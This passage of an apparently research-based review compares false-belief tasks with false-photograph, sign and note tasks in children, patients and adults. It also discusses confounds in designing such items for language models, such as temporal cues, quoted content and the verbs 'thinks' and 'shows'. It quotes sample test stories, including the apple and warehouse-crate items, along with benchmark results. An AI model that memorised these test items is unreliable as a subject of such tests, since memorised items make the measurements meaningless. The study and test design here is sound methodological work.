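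| Sign and photograph | 0.66 | 0.34 |

In the last column, only the correlation between belief and photograph was too small to distinguish from zero. Iao and Leekam note that Leekam, Perner and colleagues (2008) found a similar pattern with ordinary verbal tasks in *False signs and the non‐specificity of theory of mind*. But although a correlation of 0.52 was reliable and one of 0.26 was not, with 40 children the gap between them could easily be due to chance.

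In another experiment, Iao and Leekam gave the tasks to 18 autistic children and 18 typically developing children with similar verbal ability and non-verbal intelligence. The autistic children were older, averaging almost nine years compared with just over six. They scored above chance on photographs but not on beliefs or signs, while the typically developing children scored above chance on all three. The groups differed by about one standard deviation on beliefs and on signs, but the difference on photographs was too small to be reliable.

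As the objection predicts, the autistic children also had difficulty with a source that has no mind. However, the test of whether the gap between the groups depended on the task was not significant (p = 0.10), and scores on signs did not differ reliably from scores on photographs. The experiment gives some reason to doubt that the difficulty is specific to minds, but it doesn't firmly show that signs are harder than photographs for autistic children.

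### Brain imaging with false signs

Arora and colleagues reprint three stories from a 2009 experiment by Aichhorn and colleagues. In the belief story, Julia sees an ice cream van set off for the lake but doesn't see it turn off to the town hall. In the photograph story, she photographs the van by a pond before it moves to the market place. In the sign story, the vendor's sign still points to the lake after the van has gone to the town hall.

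In that experiment and one from 2006, an area around the left temporoparietal junction responded to sign stories about as strongly as to belief stories, and more strongly than to photograph stories. The corresponding area on the right responded less strongly to sign stories than to belief stories, and about equally to sign and photograph stories.

Schurz, Aichhorn and colleagues (2013), in *Common brain areas engaged in false belief reasoning and visual perspective taking*, suggest that the left side of the brain processes any difference in perspective, whether in someone's mind or on a signpost. Saxe and Baron-Cohen (2006), in *The neuroscience of theory of mind*, emphasise the right side, where false signs and maps produced no more activity in the 2006 experiment than stories in which something changed over time without being represented. They take this as evidence of a mechanism specialised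 for beliefs.

The ice cream stories still differ in whether the reader has to predict an action. The belief story asks where Julia will look for the van. The photograph story also mentions Julia but asks only about her picture, and the sign story asks only about the sign. The right side may therefore have responded to the prediction as well as to the belief.

### Replies to the evidence from signs

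A sign may involve a mind, because someone intends it to tell people something. If sign items therefore require some reasoning about minds, similar scores on beliefs and signs would be unsurprising. Iao and Leekam reply that the photograph in their experiment was also a clue for the child, and so a form of communication, but was less closely related to beliefs. That reply relies on the uncertain gap between 0.52 and 0.26. They have a stronger answer to the related worry that children might think about the woman who unplugged the sign. They point out that we can see an electric clock is wrong after a power cut without thinking about anyone's mind.

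Shared demands on memory and attention could also explain the correlations. Cohen and colleagues add that two separate mechanisms that mature at the same age could explain them too. Controlling for photograph scores should remove much of this shared influence, because all three tasks use the same boxes and response. But Iao and Leekam also ran control trials that tested only whether children remembered the swap. Children found these easier in the photograph task than in the belief task, and probably easier than in the sign task. The belief and sign tasks may therefore share a memory demand that photograph scores don't capture.

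Cohen and colleagues also cite the finding that adults judge beliefs faster than they judge maps and arrows. This finding doesn't rest on a correlation, and it can't be due to the documents being true records of the past.

### When people don't know the real location

In a standard false-belief story, Priya's belief conflicts with both reality and what the reader knows. A reader might understand her belief but be unable to set aside their own knowledge.

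*The special case of self-perspective inhibition in mental, but not non-mental, representation* (Hartwright, Apperly and Hansen, 2015) describes a patient with damage to the right frontal lobe who seems to have had trouble setting aside his own knowledge. He had difficulty with a false-belief task when he knew where the object had gone, but could pass when he knew only that someone had moved it.

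Apperly and colleagues removed this conflict for both beliefs and photographs. Their 11 brain-injured patients watched films in which an object was in one of two identical boxes, but they couldn't see which. In the belief films, a woman looks inside the boxes and leaves the room. A man swaps the boxes, and she returns and puts a marker on the wrong one. In the photograph films, the woman photographs the open boxes, the man swaps them, and he shows the photograph to the patients. After both kinds of film, the patients had to point to the box with the object.

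This design also addresses Leekam and Perner's objection, because the viewer uses the photograph as a clue to where the object is now. Seven patients failed both tasks and four passed both, with at least 10 of 12 answers correct counting as a pass. Three of those who failed had injuries around the left temporoparietal junction but did well on the control trials for memory and attention. One of these three also got all 12 trials right on a task about what would have happened under different circumstances, so this patient's difficulty did not extend to all reasoning about unreal situations.

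Iao and Leekam don't think the photograph task fully meets the objection. In their view, the woman's marker gives false information about the present, while the photograph gives outdated information that the viewer can use to work out the present. A patient could also pass both tasks by following the rule of choosing the other box whenever the man swapped the boxes after the woman looked or took her picture, without thinking of the belief or the photograph as false. Failing both tasks could then mean having trouble with this rule, particularly when the clue appears after the swap.

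Hartwright and colleagues varied how clearly adults knew the real situation. In one belief story, Lorraine leaves her lunch money on a side table and her daughter puts it in her purse. In the less explicit version, Liz leaves her coffee money on a desk and her son moves it to "the usual safe place". Similarly, in the explicit photograph story, a speed camera photographs a red car that the owner later paints grey. In the less explicit one, a traffic camera photographs a dark blue car that becomes "a bright colour".

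| Percentage of errors | Reality explicit | Reality vague |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1.85 | 0.93 |
| Photographs and similar sources | 2.55 | 0.69 |

People made nearly three times as many errors when the story stated reality explicitly. In the scans, however, part of the left frontal lobe, which helps people choose between competing pieces of information, responded more to explicit than to vague stories only when the question was about a belief. Hartwright and colleagues explain this using Leekam and Perner's distinction. Beliefs are about the present, so an explicit description of the present interferes with reasoning about them, whereas people can consider a photograph on its own.

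The errors don't fit this explanation well. If people can ignore the present when they think about a photograph, making the present more explicit should not affect their accuracy. Yet errors rose by 1.86 percentage points for photographs and 0.92 for beliefs. The difference between these increases was not reliable, and errors were so rare that the test was weak, but there was no sign that photographs were less affected than beliefs. In another experiment, which Saxe and Baron-Cohen summarise, brain regions involved in suppressing responses reacted equally to false beliefs and false photographs. Adults probably feel some pull from the present when they answer a question about a photograph, even though they don't need to think about the present to answer it.

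### Temporal-change cues

Differences in time also affect the wording of the stories. Photograph items tend to contain many temporal-change cues, which are words or events that show the world has changed since the content was fixed. Writers include them because they have to explain why the picture no longer matches the scene.

Schurz and colleagues reprint a document item about Amy, who drew a treehouse "three years ago", "before the storm". The family built a "new" one "last summer" and painted it red instead of blue. The question is what colour the treehouse is in Amy's drawing. A reader who knows only that the drawing is old can answer "blue". In the belief item from the same experiment, David assumes that Ethan has seen a spider when Ethan thinks he has seen a burglar. This item contains no dates, and nothing in it changes over time. A dissociation between the two items could therefore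 come entirely from the time cues.

The most widely used photograph items have the same weakness. In an example by Saxe and Kanwisher, someone photographs an apple on a tree, and the wind blows the apple to the ground while the film develops. The versions below show what a reader or language model can answer by following the rule "give the earlier location".

| Version | Story and test sentence | Right answer | Does the rule work? |
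|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the original | Ana photographs an apple on a tree. While the film develops, the wind blows the apple to the ground. The developed photograph shows the apple on the | tree | Yes |
| No photograph | An apple hangs on a tree. Half an hour later, the wind blows it to the ground. Earlier, the apple was on the | tree | Yes, with no source to track |
| Photograph after the change | An apple hangs on a tree. Half an hour later, the wind blows it to the ground. Ana photographs it there. The developed photograph shows the apple on the | ground | No |
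| No temporal-change cues | The photograph shows the apple on the tree. The apple is on the ground. In the photograph, the apple is on the | tree | No, but copying the location from the sentence about the photograph does |

If a model's log-odds score for "tree" is the same with and without the photograph, its success on the original item is not evidence that it inferred what the photograph shows. The version in which Ana takes her picture after the wind is a better test. It keeps the change, the delay and the developed film but reverses the answer, so a model that treats "photograph" as another word for "earlier" will get it wrong.

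That version also removes a bias from the contrast D. In an ordinary true item nothing changes, so cues such as "in the meantime" or "since then" appear only in false items. When Ana photographs the apple on the ground, the item is true but still contains these cues.

Single words can also reveal the answer. "Old" in "the old photograph shows" points to the earlier location. "Today the apple is on the ground" marks the ground as the current location, so the reader can rule it out. If the picture and an event are both dated, the reader can match the dates. Tense is easier to miss as a cue, but if the story says that the apple was on the tree and is on the ground, a reader can choose the location that goes with "was". Models may well process a photograph's content much as they process any statement in the past tense. The belief item usually gives less help, because "Ana thinks the apple is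 on the" uses the same tense as the sentence about reality.

Temporal cues don't always make an item easier. Perner and colleagues asked children what had been on a doll's shirt before it changed. 74% of answers were correct when the question identified the picture as the one they had removed, but only 57% were correct when it referred to a moment, such as when the camera clicked. Neither question asked about the content of a belief or photograph, so the time phrase may have caused the difficulty. If only the document items include such a phrase, photographs could look harder for young children and easier for a language model.

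The simplest remedy is to give both items the same cues and use a document about the present. A live picture works well for the apple story: "A screen shows a live picture of the apple on the tree. The picture freezes. Then the wind blows the apple to the ground. According to the screen, the apple is on the". The matching belief item is: "Ana sees the apple on the tree. She turns away. Then the wind blows the apple to the ground. Ana thinks the apple is on the". Each story also needs a version in which the wind blows before the picture freezes or Ana turns away, so that "ground" is the right answer.

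## Causal history: how the content got into the head or onto the page

The stories about the apple and the frozen screen use the same time cues, but the content reaches the two sources differently. Ana sees the apple herself, while a camera supplies the picture on the screen. The causal history of a source's content is the chain of events that put it in the agent's mind or on the document. If one source has a longer chain than the other, people may answer questions about it more slowly or less accurately for that reason alone.

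### The routes

An agent may form a belief by seeing something, hearing about it, reading about it or inferring it. A machine may record a document's content, a person may write it, or someone may copy it from another document. The table pairs the ways Priya could form her belief with their nearest counterparts for a document in the same warehouse.

| How Priya comes to believe the crate is in bay 3 | Nearest counterpart for a document | What the belief requires in addition |
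|---|---|---|
| She sees it there | A scanner reads the crate's tag and lists it in bay 3 | Nothing, if the crate is in plain view |
| A colleague tells her | The colleague writes it in the ledger | She has to trust the colleague |
| She reads it in the ledger | A clerk copies the entry onto a card | She has to trust the ledger |
| She infers it from wheel marks on the floor | A program calculates it from the forklift's route | She has to find the marks convincing |

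Trust matters because an agent can reject information, while a ledger contains whatever someone writes in it. *The Theory of Mind Utility* (2026) discusses a story in which Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she believes the label. If someone she trusts tells her that the bag holds popcorn, she changes her mind, but the label still reads "chocolate". A question about Sam's belief therefore requires the reader to consider everything she has learned, while a question about the label requires only the printed word.

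Language models have difficulty judging when evidence is strong enough to change someone's mind. In one story from *MuSeToM* (Chan, Chung and colleagues, 2026), a barista named Noor believes a pitcher contains oat milk. Tasting almond in the foam gives her good reason to think it contains almond milk, but merely noticing a carton of almond milk nearby does not. Models often predicted that she would change her mind in both cases. In 138 sets of items with the same story, prior belief and sense, they judged both the convincing clue and the merely suggestive one correctly in 26.7% of pairs, where guessing would give 25%. When the second clue was irrelevant rather than suggestive, they got both right in 47.4% of pairs.

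If Priya infers the crate's location from wheel marks while the document item uses a ledger entry, a model may do worse on the belief item because it has trouble weighing evidence. A better pair has Priya see the crate in plain view and the document record a scan of its tag, because neither involves judging whether to accept the information.

### Why a note is a hard control

A note's content resembles a belief's in form, but people usually write notes because of what they believe. In the purse film by Cohen and colleagues, viewers see the woman, Bridget, write her note but never see the words. To work out what she wrote, they may first infer what she believes and then assume she wrote it down. A question about her belief requires only the first step.

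If working out Bridget's belief takes 2,000 milliseconds and inferring her note from that belief takes another 130, people would answer questions about notes 130 milliseconds more slowly, whether or not the purse had moved. Cohen and colleagues' second experiment showed this pattern, though a specialised mechanism that made every belief easier to judge could also produce it.

The belief can also depend on the document. Sam gets her belief by reading the label, so a reader has to consider the label before her belief. If extra steps take time, people should answer faster about the document in this story and about the belief in Bridget's film.

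Photographs largely avoid this problem, since a camera records the drawer in front of it whatever the photographer believes. The problem therefore can't easily explain the 63-millisecond advantage for beliefs over photographs in the experiments by Samuel and colleagues. But photographs bring back the difference in time.

Cohen and colleagues gave reasons to doubt that viewers work out the note from the belief. First, they argued that this explanation already gives beliefs a special role, because it makes them the basis for understanding notes. This argument gives the specialised account little support, since people could use the same general ability for both steps. Second, nothing in the film requires viewers to think about Bridget's belief. They could reason directly that the purse is in the left drawer, so a note about its location will say "left".

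Third, they cited a 1992 experiment by Charman and Baron-Cohen in which autistic children watched an experimenter draw an object, which was then swapped for another. The children could say what was in the drawing even though they failed a similar false-belief task, so they apparently didn't need to consider what the experimenter believed. However, a child who watches someone draw may see what is on the paper, and Bridget's viewers didn't have that help.

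A direct test would separate the note from its writer's belief. If Bridget puts the purse in the left drawer but writes "right" to mislead someone, viewers who rely on her belief should tend to answer "left" when asked about the note. Another option is a document with no writer, such as a scanner printout that reads "The purse is in the left drawer". Its content is a sentence about the present but doesn't come from anyone's belief about the purse.

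### One film and four experiments

Each viewer judged both belief and note sentences about the same films. A session had 12 sentences of each type (true belief, false belief, true note and false note) and 44 fillers about things like the colour of a book. "Yes" was the right answer half the time. After each film, viewers pointed to where the purse really was, so they had to keep track of it.

The four experiments tested 250 undergraduates, and the analysis included 226 of them. It left out 20 who scored too poorly and 4 who had too few trials because of a computer fault. The time gap in the table is the average response time for notes minus the average for beliefs, so a positive number means people were faster on beliefs.

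| Experiment | People analysed | Whose belief | Time gap, false items (ms) | Time gap, true items (ms) | Accuracy, false belief / false note | Accuracy, true belief / true note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | Bridget's | 274 | 59 | 93.2% / 88.8% | 95.3% / 94.8% |
| 2 | 52 | Bridget's | 132 | 133 | 96.7% / 91.0% | 97.4% / 97.5% |
| 3 | 63 | The friend's | 80 | 51 | 94.3% / 89.8% | 95.7% / 96.7% |
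| 4 | 63 | The friend's | 167 | 12 | 90.1% / 83.8% | 96.1% / 94.7% |

On false items, people judged beliefs faster and more accurately in all four experiments, so they were not giving up accuracy for speed. All these differences were statistically reliable, although the 80-millisecond difference in Experiment 3 only just reached the usual threshold. On true items, the only reliable difference was the 133-millisecond one in Experiment 2.

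Experiment 3 again used the "thinks" and "shows" sentences of Experiment 1, and Experiment 4 again used the "In her mind" and "In the note" sentences of Experiment 2. The effect of falsity on response times differed reliably between beliefs and notes in Experiments 1 and 4, but not in Experiments 2 and 3. Neither the wording nor the change from Bridget's belief to the friend's explains this pattern by itself.

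### A note and a phone call

Experiments 3 and 4 tested whether people had been slower on notes because they had to work out Bridget's belief first. In the new story, Bridget hides the purse, writes a note about where it is and tells her friend over the phone. The belief sentences now concern the friend, who has not seen where the purse went. Both the note and the friend's belief therefore come from Bridget's belief. If viewers start from Bridget's belief, they need a second step to answer a question about either the note or the friend's belief.

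The new instructions also removed a difference in emphasis. The instructions in the first two experiments mentioned that Bridget left a note about the purse's location, but not that she had a belief about it. Those in the last two described the note and the phone call in almost the same words.

People were still faster on beliefs. In Experiment 3, they took 2,355 milliseconds for false beliefs and 2,435 for false notes. In Experiment 4, they took 2,417 and 2,584. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the extra step does not explain the advantage for beliefs.

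However, it may explain part of it. Averaged over true and false items, the gap was about 150 milliseconds in the first two experiments and 78 in the last two. Based on the published test statistics, this drop is about twice its standard error, so it could be due to chance, but that is not very likely. The drop was also uneven. For false items, the gap shrank from 274 to 80 milliseconds between Experiments 1 and 3, but grew from 132 to 167 between Experiments 2 and 4.

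The drop may also have occurred because the friend gives viewers fewer signs of having a mind. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a mechanism for understanding minds responds most strongly to cues such as gaze, movement and actions directed at objects. Viewers see Bridget handle the purse, but the friend is only someone on the phone. The participants in the last two experiments were also about three or four years older on average and responded more slowly overall.

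The phone call may not have made the two chains equally long for viewers. Bridget and her friend believe the same thing in every film, so viewers could answer a question about the friend by thinking only of Bridget. The phrase "in her mind" fits either woman, although the instructions asked viewers to think about the friend. Anyone who took this shortcut would again need one step for the belief and two for the note. The film could prevent this by showing Bridget learning of the move after the call. Her belief would then be true, while the friend's belief and the note would still be false.

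Speech also differs from writing in that the friend could mishear Bridget, forget what she said or doubt it. A careful viewer therefore has more to consider about the friend than about the note, which should make the belief questions slower. This difference can't explain why people answered them faster, but others could. The note stays in the room with the officemate, so viewers may wonder whether he changed it. The note is also less useful once the friend knows where the purse is, so viewers may pay less attention to it.

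### Specialisation or practice

Cohen and colleagues take all four experiments as evidence of a specialised mechanism, but adults may simply have had more practice with beliefs. Cohen and colleagues accept that their experiments cannot show whether the specialisation appears early in life or develops with experience, but give several reasons to favour an early origin.

One argument is that autistic and typically developing children already differ at preschool age, before they have had much practice. This argument holds only if autistic children have a difficulty specific to beliefs, which the experiments with signs give reason to doubt.

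Another question is how practice could produce the advantage. To get more practice with beliefs than with notes, a learning system must tell them apart, and Cohen and colleagues argue that this already requires some specialisation. If it can't, practice with beliefs should help just as much with notes. But recognising the word "thinks" may be enough to tell them apart, and practice need not transfer completely. In Slaughter's training study, practice with beliefs did not improve children's answers about photographs.

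A reviewer of the paper noted that chess players may play worse with unfamiliar pieces, yet nobody would conclude from this that people have a special mechanism for ordinary ones. Cohen and colleagues reply that someone who had learned with the unusual pieces would have the opposite difficulty. Adults, by contrast, see notes, signs and maps throughout their lives and never see a belief, yet they judge beliefs faster.

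However, people can see many notes without practising the task in the film. They usually find out what a note says by reading it and seldom have to work out the contents of one they can't see, whereas they have to infer other people's beliefs all the time. The four experiments are therefore good evidence that adults judge false beliefs faster than false notes they haven't read, but don't rule out practice as the reason. Cohen and colleagues suggest comparing false beliefs with false notes or signs in preschoolers to find out when the advantage appears.

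### Stated and inferred content in stories for language models

Cohen and colleagues hid the note's words from viewers because nobody can see a belief either. People who write stories for language models often quote the document but, as in the passages that Trott and colleagues used, leave the reader to infer the belief from who saw what.

A typical document item is: "The ledger reads, 'The crate is in bay 3.' The driver moves the crate to bay 5. According to the ledger, the crate is in bay". The belief item is: "The crate is in bay 3. Priya looks at it and goes to lunch. The driver moves the crate to bay 5. Priya thinks the crate is in bay". The answer to both is 3, and both stories mention each bay once before the test sentence. But a model can copy the ledger answer from the quotation, whereas to answer about Priya it has to infer that she missed the move.

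Suppose that having an answer to copy adds 1.5 to the log-odds score, and that the type of source has no effect. The belief item might score 1 and the document item 2.5, so the model would appear better at documents. Subtracting the score on a true version of each item would not necessarily correct this. If the driver never moves the crate, bay 3 is the only location in the story, and both true items might score 4. D would then be (1 − 4) − (2.5 − 4) = −1.5, entirely because of the quotation.

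The solution is to state the content for both sources or withhold it for both. In each story below, the test sentence comes last.

| | Belief item | Document item |
|---|---|---|
| Content stated | Priya thinks the crate is in bay 3. She goes to lunch. The driver moves the crate to bay 5. Priya thinks the crate is in bay | The scanner lists the crate in bay 3. It loses its signal. The driver moves the crate to bay 5. The scanner lists the crate in bay |
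| Content withheld | The crate is in bay 3. Priya looks at it. She goes to lunch. The driver moves the crate to bay 5. Priya thinks the crate is in bay | The crate is in bay 3. The scanner reads its tag. It loses its signal. The driver moves the crate to bay 5. The scanner lists the crate in bay |

In the invented example, both sources would gain 1.5 in the first row and neither would in the second, so the difference between them would be zero in both rows. But the rows test different abilities. In the first, the story states the content, and a model only has to keep it separate from the crate's real location. The second row also requires the model to infer what Priya believes or the scanner lists, because the story leaves that out. If an advantage for beliefs appeared only in the second row, it would suggest that the model is better at inferring what people believe than what documents contain.

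A writer can also give partial help by adding "Priya does not see the move" or "The scanner does not register the move". *Perceptions to Beliefs* (2024) gave models similar help. It first asked them which characters had perceived each piece of information, then gave them the correct answers and asked what the characters believed. If a model does well only with this help, it probably has trouble tracking who saw what.

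*Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues, 2023) shows how much stating a belief can matter. The stories about Noor come from its test set. Each story has one version that states her initial belief that the pitcher contains oat milk, and another that omits that sentence. A coworker then replaces the oat milk with almond milk, and Noor either sees this or doesn't. The table gives the accuracy of a 2023 version of GPT-4, which was given no worked examples or instructions to reason step by step.

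| Question | Truth of Noor's final belief | Initial belief withheld | Initial belief stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does she believe, given what she saw? | True | 99% | 91% |
| | False | 98% | 99% |
| What will she do, given what she saw? | True | 98% | 98% |
| | False | 81% | 92% |
| What does she believe, given what she did? | True | 86% | 62% |
| | False | 53% | 77% |

The extra sentence seems to have made GPT-4 more likely to answer "oat milk", which is correct about her belief if she misses the swap but wrong if she sees it. In the last pair of rows, accuracy on false items minus accuracy on true items rose from −33 to +15 percentage points. If a researcher added this sentence to only the belief items and left the document items unchanged, D would rise by 48 points.

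The true and false items therefore also need the same treatment. If the belief items state what Priya thinks before the driver moves the crate, the document items should state what the scanner lists at that point. In the true versions, Priya watches the move and the scanner registers it, so the earlier statement is out of date in both the belief and document items.

Quoting the answer also helps with questions that have nothing to do with minds. In *Inferential Question Answering*, Mozafari, Zamani and colleagues (2026) tested programs that search for passages relevant to a question. When passages gave only clues to the answer, the most successful program ranked a useful passage first for 13% of questions, compared with 53% on ordinary Wikipedia passages. Finding a passage is a different task from understanding it, and the two sets of questions may not have been equally hard. Still, a document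 advantage in a story could come from the same difference between finding an answer and inferring it.

In *OmniToM*, Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026) asked models to list the facts in a story and what each character believed. They scored each list from 0 to 100 for how well it matched a reference list. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 78 on facts and 53 on characters' beliefs about the world, and the other eight models also did worse on beliefs. Having to infer who knows what probably contributed to the gap. But another model wrote the reference lists, and it may be less clear which beliefs belong on such a list than which facts do. The stories also had no matching questions about documents, so the gap may not be specific to beliefs.

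Stating the content can make the items too easy for newer models. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, hid two facts among about 10,000 characters of unrelated sentences and asked questions that required both. Every leading model they tested answered correctly at least 98% of the time. Such models would probably make no mistakes on a four-sentence story about a crate, so researchers would have to rely on the log-odds scores.

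Withholding the content also has a drawback, because the reader must then know how the source gets its information. Readers will know that Priya believes the crate is where she saw it, but some may not know what a tag scanner does. A shorter control item can check whether they do: "The crate is in bay 3. The scanner reads its tag. The scanner lists the crate in bay". Gandhi and colleagues included a similar check for beliefs, and all the models they tested could infer a character's initial belief from what the character had seen or done. If a model scores lower on the scanner control than on the matching control about Priya, the writer should explain the scanner or choose a more familiar document.

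## The reporting verb: "thinks", "says" and "shows"

The test sentences in the last warehouse stories were "Priya thinks the crate is in bay" and "The scanner lists the crate in bay". Only the first contains "is", which ties the location to the present and may draw a reader towards the crate's current location. The reporting verb, which links a source to its content, causes this difference. Changing "Anna thinks" to "the note shows" alters four things at once.

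| What changes | "Anna thinks the purse is in the left drawer" | "The note shows the purse in the left drawer" |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A person | An object |
| Verb | Names a mental state | Describes what a document makes visible |
| Suggestion about truth | A weak hint that Anna is wrong | Can imply that the purse is there |
| What follows the verb | A full clause | A full clause, or just a thing and a place |

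The difference in grammar is the easiest of these to fix. "Anna thinks the purse in the left drawer" isn't grammatical, so the writer has to use a full clause, "the purse is in the left drawer", for both sources. It is harder to match what the verbs suggest about truth.

### What each verb suggests about truth

A factive verb, such as "knows", presupposes that the clause after it is true. "Anna knows the purse is in the left drawer" is odd if the purse is somewhere else. The presupposition survives negation, so "Anna doesn't know the purse is in the left drawer" still implies that it is there. "Thinks" is not factive, because "Anna doesn't think the purse is in the left drawer" implies nothing about where the purse is.

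"Thinks" can still hint at an error, because a speaker could have chosen "knows". Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, compare "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" with "Alex knows that Bo went to the store". Someone who is sure Bo went would normally say "knows", so "thinks" suggests the speaker is unsure or believes Bo stayed at home. Linguists call this hint an anti-presupposition. It is only a hint, since the speaker can add "and he's right" without contradiction. But it may be stronger in a false-belief story than in conversation. The narrator has already said where the object is, so "thinks" can't mean that the narrator is unsure, which leaves the explanation that the character is wrong.

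"Shows" has two uses. "The painting shows Anna on a horse" describes a picture, and it can be true even if Anna has never ridden. "The receipt shows that Anna paid" offers evidence that she did, and it would be strange to add "but she didn't". This implication disappears under negation, unlike that of "knows", since "The receipt doesn't show that Anna paid" leaves open whether she did. "Shows" is therefore not strictly factive, but people can easily read it as a claim that the clause is true when a full clause follows. Adding a full clause to match the grammar of "thinks" makes this reading more likely.

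"Says" carries neither suggestion. We can add "but it isn't" to both "The note says the purse is in the left drawer" and "Anna says the purse is in the left drawer".

The hints in "thinks" and "shows" shift the contrast D in the same direction. Suppose again that an unbiased model scores 2 on false items and 3 on true ones, whatever the source, and that each hint changes a score by half a point.

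| | False item | True item | False − true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, no hint | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Agent, "thinks" hints at error | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Document, no hint | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Document, "shows" implies truth | 1.5 | 3.5 | −2 |

Without the hints, D is −1 − (−1) = 0. With them it is 0 − (−2) = 2, twice the value that a half-point pull from "thinks" alone produced earlier.

### Frames that fit both sources

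The simplest remedy is to use the same words for both sources. Each option has a cost, usually on the agent's side.

| Frame | Fits a person? | Fits a document? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| "thinks" | Yes | No | Has no document version |
| "shows" | Only for something the person does | Yes | Can imply truth |
| "says" | Yes | Yes | A person can say what they don't believe |
| "according to" | Yes | Yes | Suggests that the person has said it |
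| "in her mind" / "in the note" | Needs its own noun | Needs its own noun | Sounds unusual for both |

"Says" gives the closest match in wording, but it changes the question from what Anna believes to what she said. If Anna hides the purse on the left and tells a thief it is on the right, the answer to "Anna says the purse is in the" is "right", while the answer to "Anna thinks the purse is in the" is "left". Even when Anna is honest, a reader can answer the first question by remembering her words. The verb also describes different things for the two sources, since Anna spoke at a particular moment, while the note's text stays the same until someone changes it. "Says" suits a comparison of speech with writing better than a comparison of belief with writing.

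"According to" doesn't need a verb, and the clause after it can be identical for both sources. It signals that the speaker is not vouching for the claim, which may also hint that the claim is wrong. This matters less than the hint in "thinks", because a hint that is equally strong for Anna and the note cancels out of both D and the plain difference. However, "according to Anna" usually reports something she said. If she says nothing in the story, readers will probably take the phrase to mean her belief, but the story should not include a lie or a conversation that could give the question a different answer.

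"In her mind" doesn't suggest speech, but people seldom write "in her mind, the purse is in the left drawer" about someone who is right. The phrase may therefore hint at error more strongly than "thinks" does. Children also find such wording difficult, as their very low scores for "In Mary's head" showed. Readers can briefly mistake "in the note" for the purse's location.

### Does "thinks" explain the adults' advantage for beliefs?

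The purse-film experiments by Cohen and colleagues allow a partial test, because Experiments 1 and 3 used "thinks" and "shows" while Experiments 2 and 4 used "In her mind" and "In the note". A reviewer suggested that viewers might have contrasted "thinks" with "knows" and concluded that the woman was wrong.

A viewer who takes "thinks" as a sign of error will lean towards "yes" when the sentence names the empty drawer and "no" when it names the drawer with the purse. Both answers are right if the belief is false and wrong if it is true. A viewer who takes "shows" to imply truth will lean the other way, which is wrong for a false note and right for a true one. With either bias, falsity should slow people less and cause fewer errors for beliefs than for notes. The effect should appear in Experiments 1 and 3, but be weaker or absent in 2 and 4.

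The table gives D for each experiment. A negative D for time, or a positive D for accuracy, means that falsity impaired performance less when the source was a person. The p-value is the probability of a D at least as far from zero as the one observed if the true value were zero.

| Experiment | Wording | D for time (ms) | p | D for accuracy (points) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "thinks" / "shows" | −215 | 0.002 | 3.9 | 0.086 |
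| 3 | "thinks" / "shows" | −29 | 0.60 | 5.5 | 0.002 |
| 2 | "In her mind" / "In the note" | 1 | 0.99 | 5.8 | 0.008 |
| 4 | "In her mind" / "In the note" | −155 | 0.006 | 4.9 | 0.10 |

Cohen and colleagues count six of these eight results as showing the effect, with at least one in every experiment, and conclude that "thinks" was not the source of the main differences. Only four meet the usual threshold of 0.05, one in each experiment. Their argument still holds under this stricter count, because two of the four come from each wording.

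Counting significant results is a crude way to compare wordings, though. The average D for time is −122 milliseconds with "thinks" and "shows" and −77 with the other wording, a difference in the direction that the reviewer's objection implies. For accuracy, the averages are 4.7 and 5.4 points, a slight difference in the opposite direction. The standard error of the 45-millisecond difference in time, calculated from the published test statistics, is about 59 milliseconds. The wording could therefore have moved D by as much as −160 milliseconds, which is larger than the average D over all four experiments (−100), or it could have had no effect.

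A study of the same design would need roughly 3,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 45 milliseconds. It would probably need far fewer if each person saw both wordings, because differences in people's general speed would then matter less. A new study could also change one verb at a time, since Cohen and colleagues replaced "thinks" and "shows" together and a change in D could have come from either.

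The word "thinks" can't be the cause of the advantage on false items, because people were still faster and more accurate on false beliefs than on false notes when the sentences used "In her mind" and "In the note" instead. "In her mind" could also have hinted at error, but to explain the result it would have had to do so about as strongly as "thinks". Cohen and colleagues suspect that people sometimes take "thinks" to mean that someone may be wrong, but say they did not design the four experiments to detect this.

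### "Thinks" and "looks for" in 41 models

Experiments with language models have measured the effect of "thinks" more directly. Trott and colleagues gave 192 passages to people and 41 models. Half of the passages end with a belief, as in "Ed thinks the keys are in the", and half end with an action, as in "Ed goes to get the keys from the".

People's odds of choosing the object's old location were about 2.8 times as high after "thinks" as after the action wording, controlling for whether the character had seen the move and the order in which the passage mentioned the locations. For the median model, the odds were about 2.9 times as high, and the human effect fell at the 49th percentile of the models' effects. The effect tended to be stronger in larger models. It also appeared in all seven additional models, most of which had around 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

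People differed much more from the models in how far they took account of whether the character had seen the move, and this effect was larger in people than in any of the 41 models. Trott and colleagues suggest that the association between "thinks" and error could be learned from the statistics of language alone, because writers often use "thinks" when a claim is doubtful or false. Tracking what each character saw may require more than that.

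But the size of the verb effect depends on what "thinks" is compared with, and the action wording isn't neutral either. "Ed goes to get the keys from the hall" implies that the keys are in the hall and that he will come back with them. This may draw people and models towards the real location, in which case "thinks" would account for only part of the difference. A third wording, such as "According to Ed, the keys are in the", would help show how much each of the first two contributes.

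### What the verb does to true and false items

Kouwenhoven and colleagues gave the same passages to 17 models from six families and analyzed true and false items separately. "Thinks" raised accuracy on false beliefs and lowered it on true ones. The table shows this for the OLMo 2 family at the end of the models' initial training on text. OLMo 2's developers publish its training data, so the researchers were able to check that it did not contain the test passages. The last column shows how much the gap between false and true items changed when the sentence used "thinks" instead of the action.

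| Parameters | False belief: action → "thinks" | True belief: action → "thinks" | Change in false − true (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% → 29% | 77% → 75% | 6 |
| 7 billion | 4% → 56% | 100% → 69% | 83 |
| 13 billion | 54% → 94% | 90% → 19% | 110 |
| 32 billion | 83% → 98% | 75% → 35% | 54 |

If a researcher changed the verb in the belief items but not in the document items, D would rise by the number in the last column. For the model with 13 billion parameters, changing those few words at the end of each passage would raise D by 110 percentage points.

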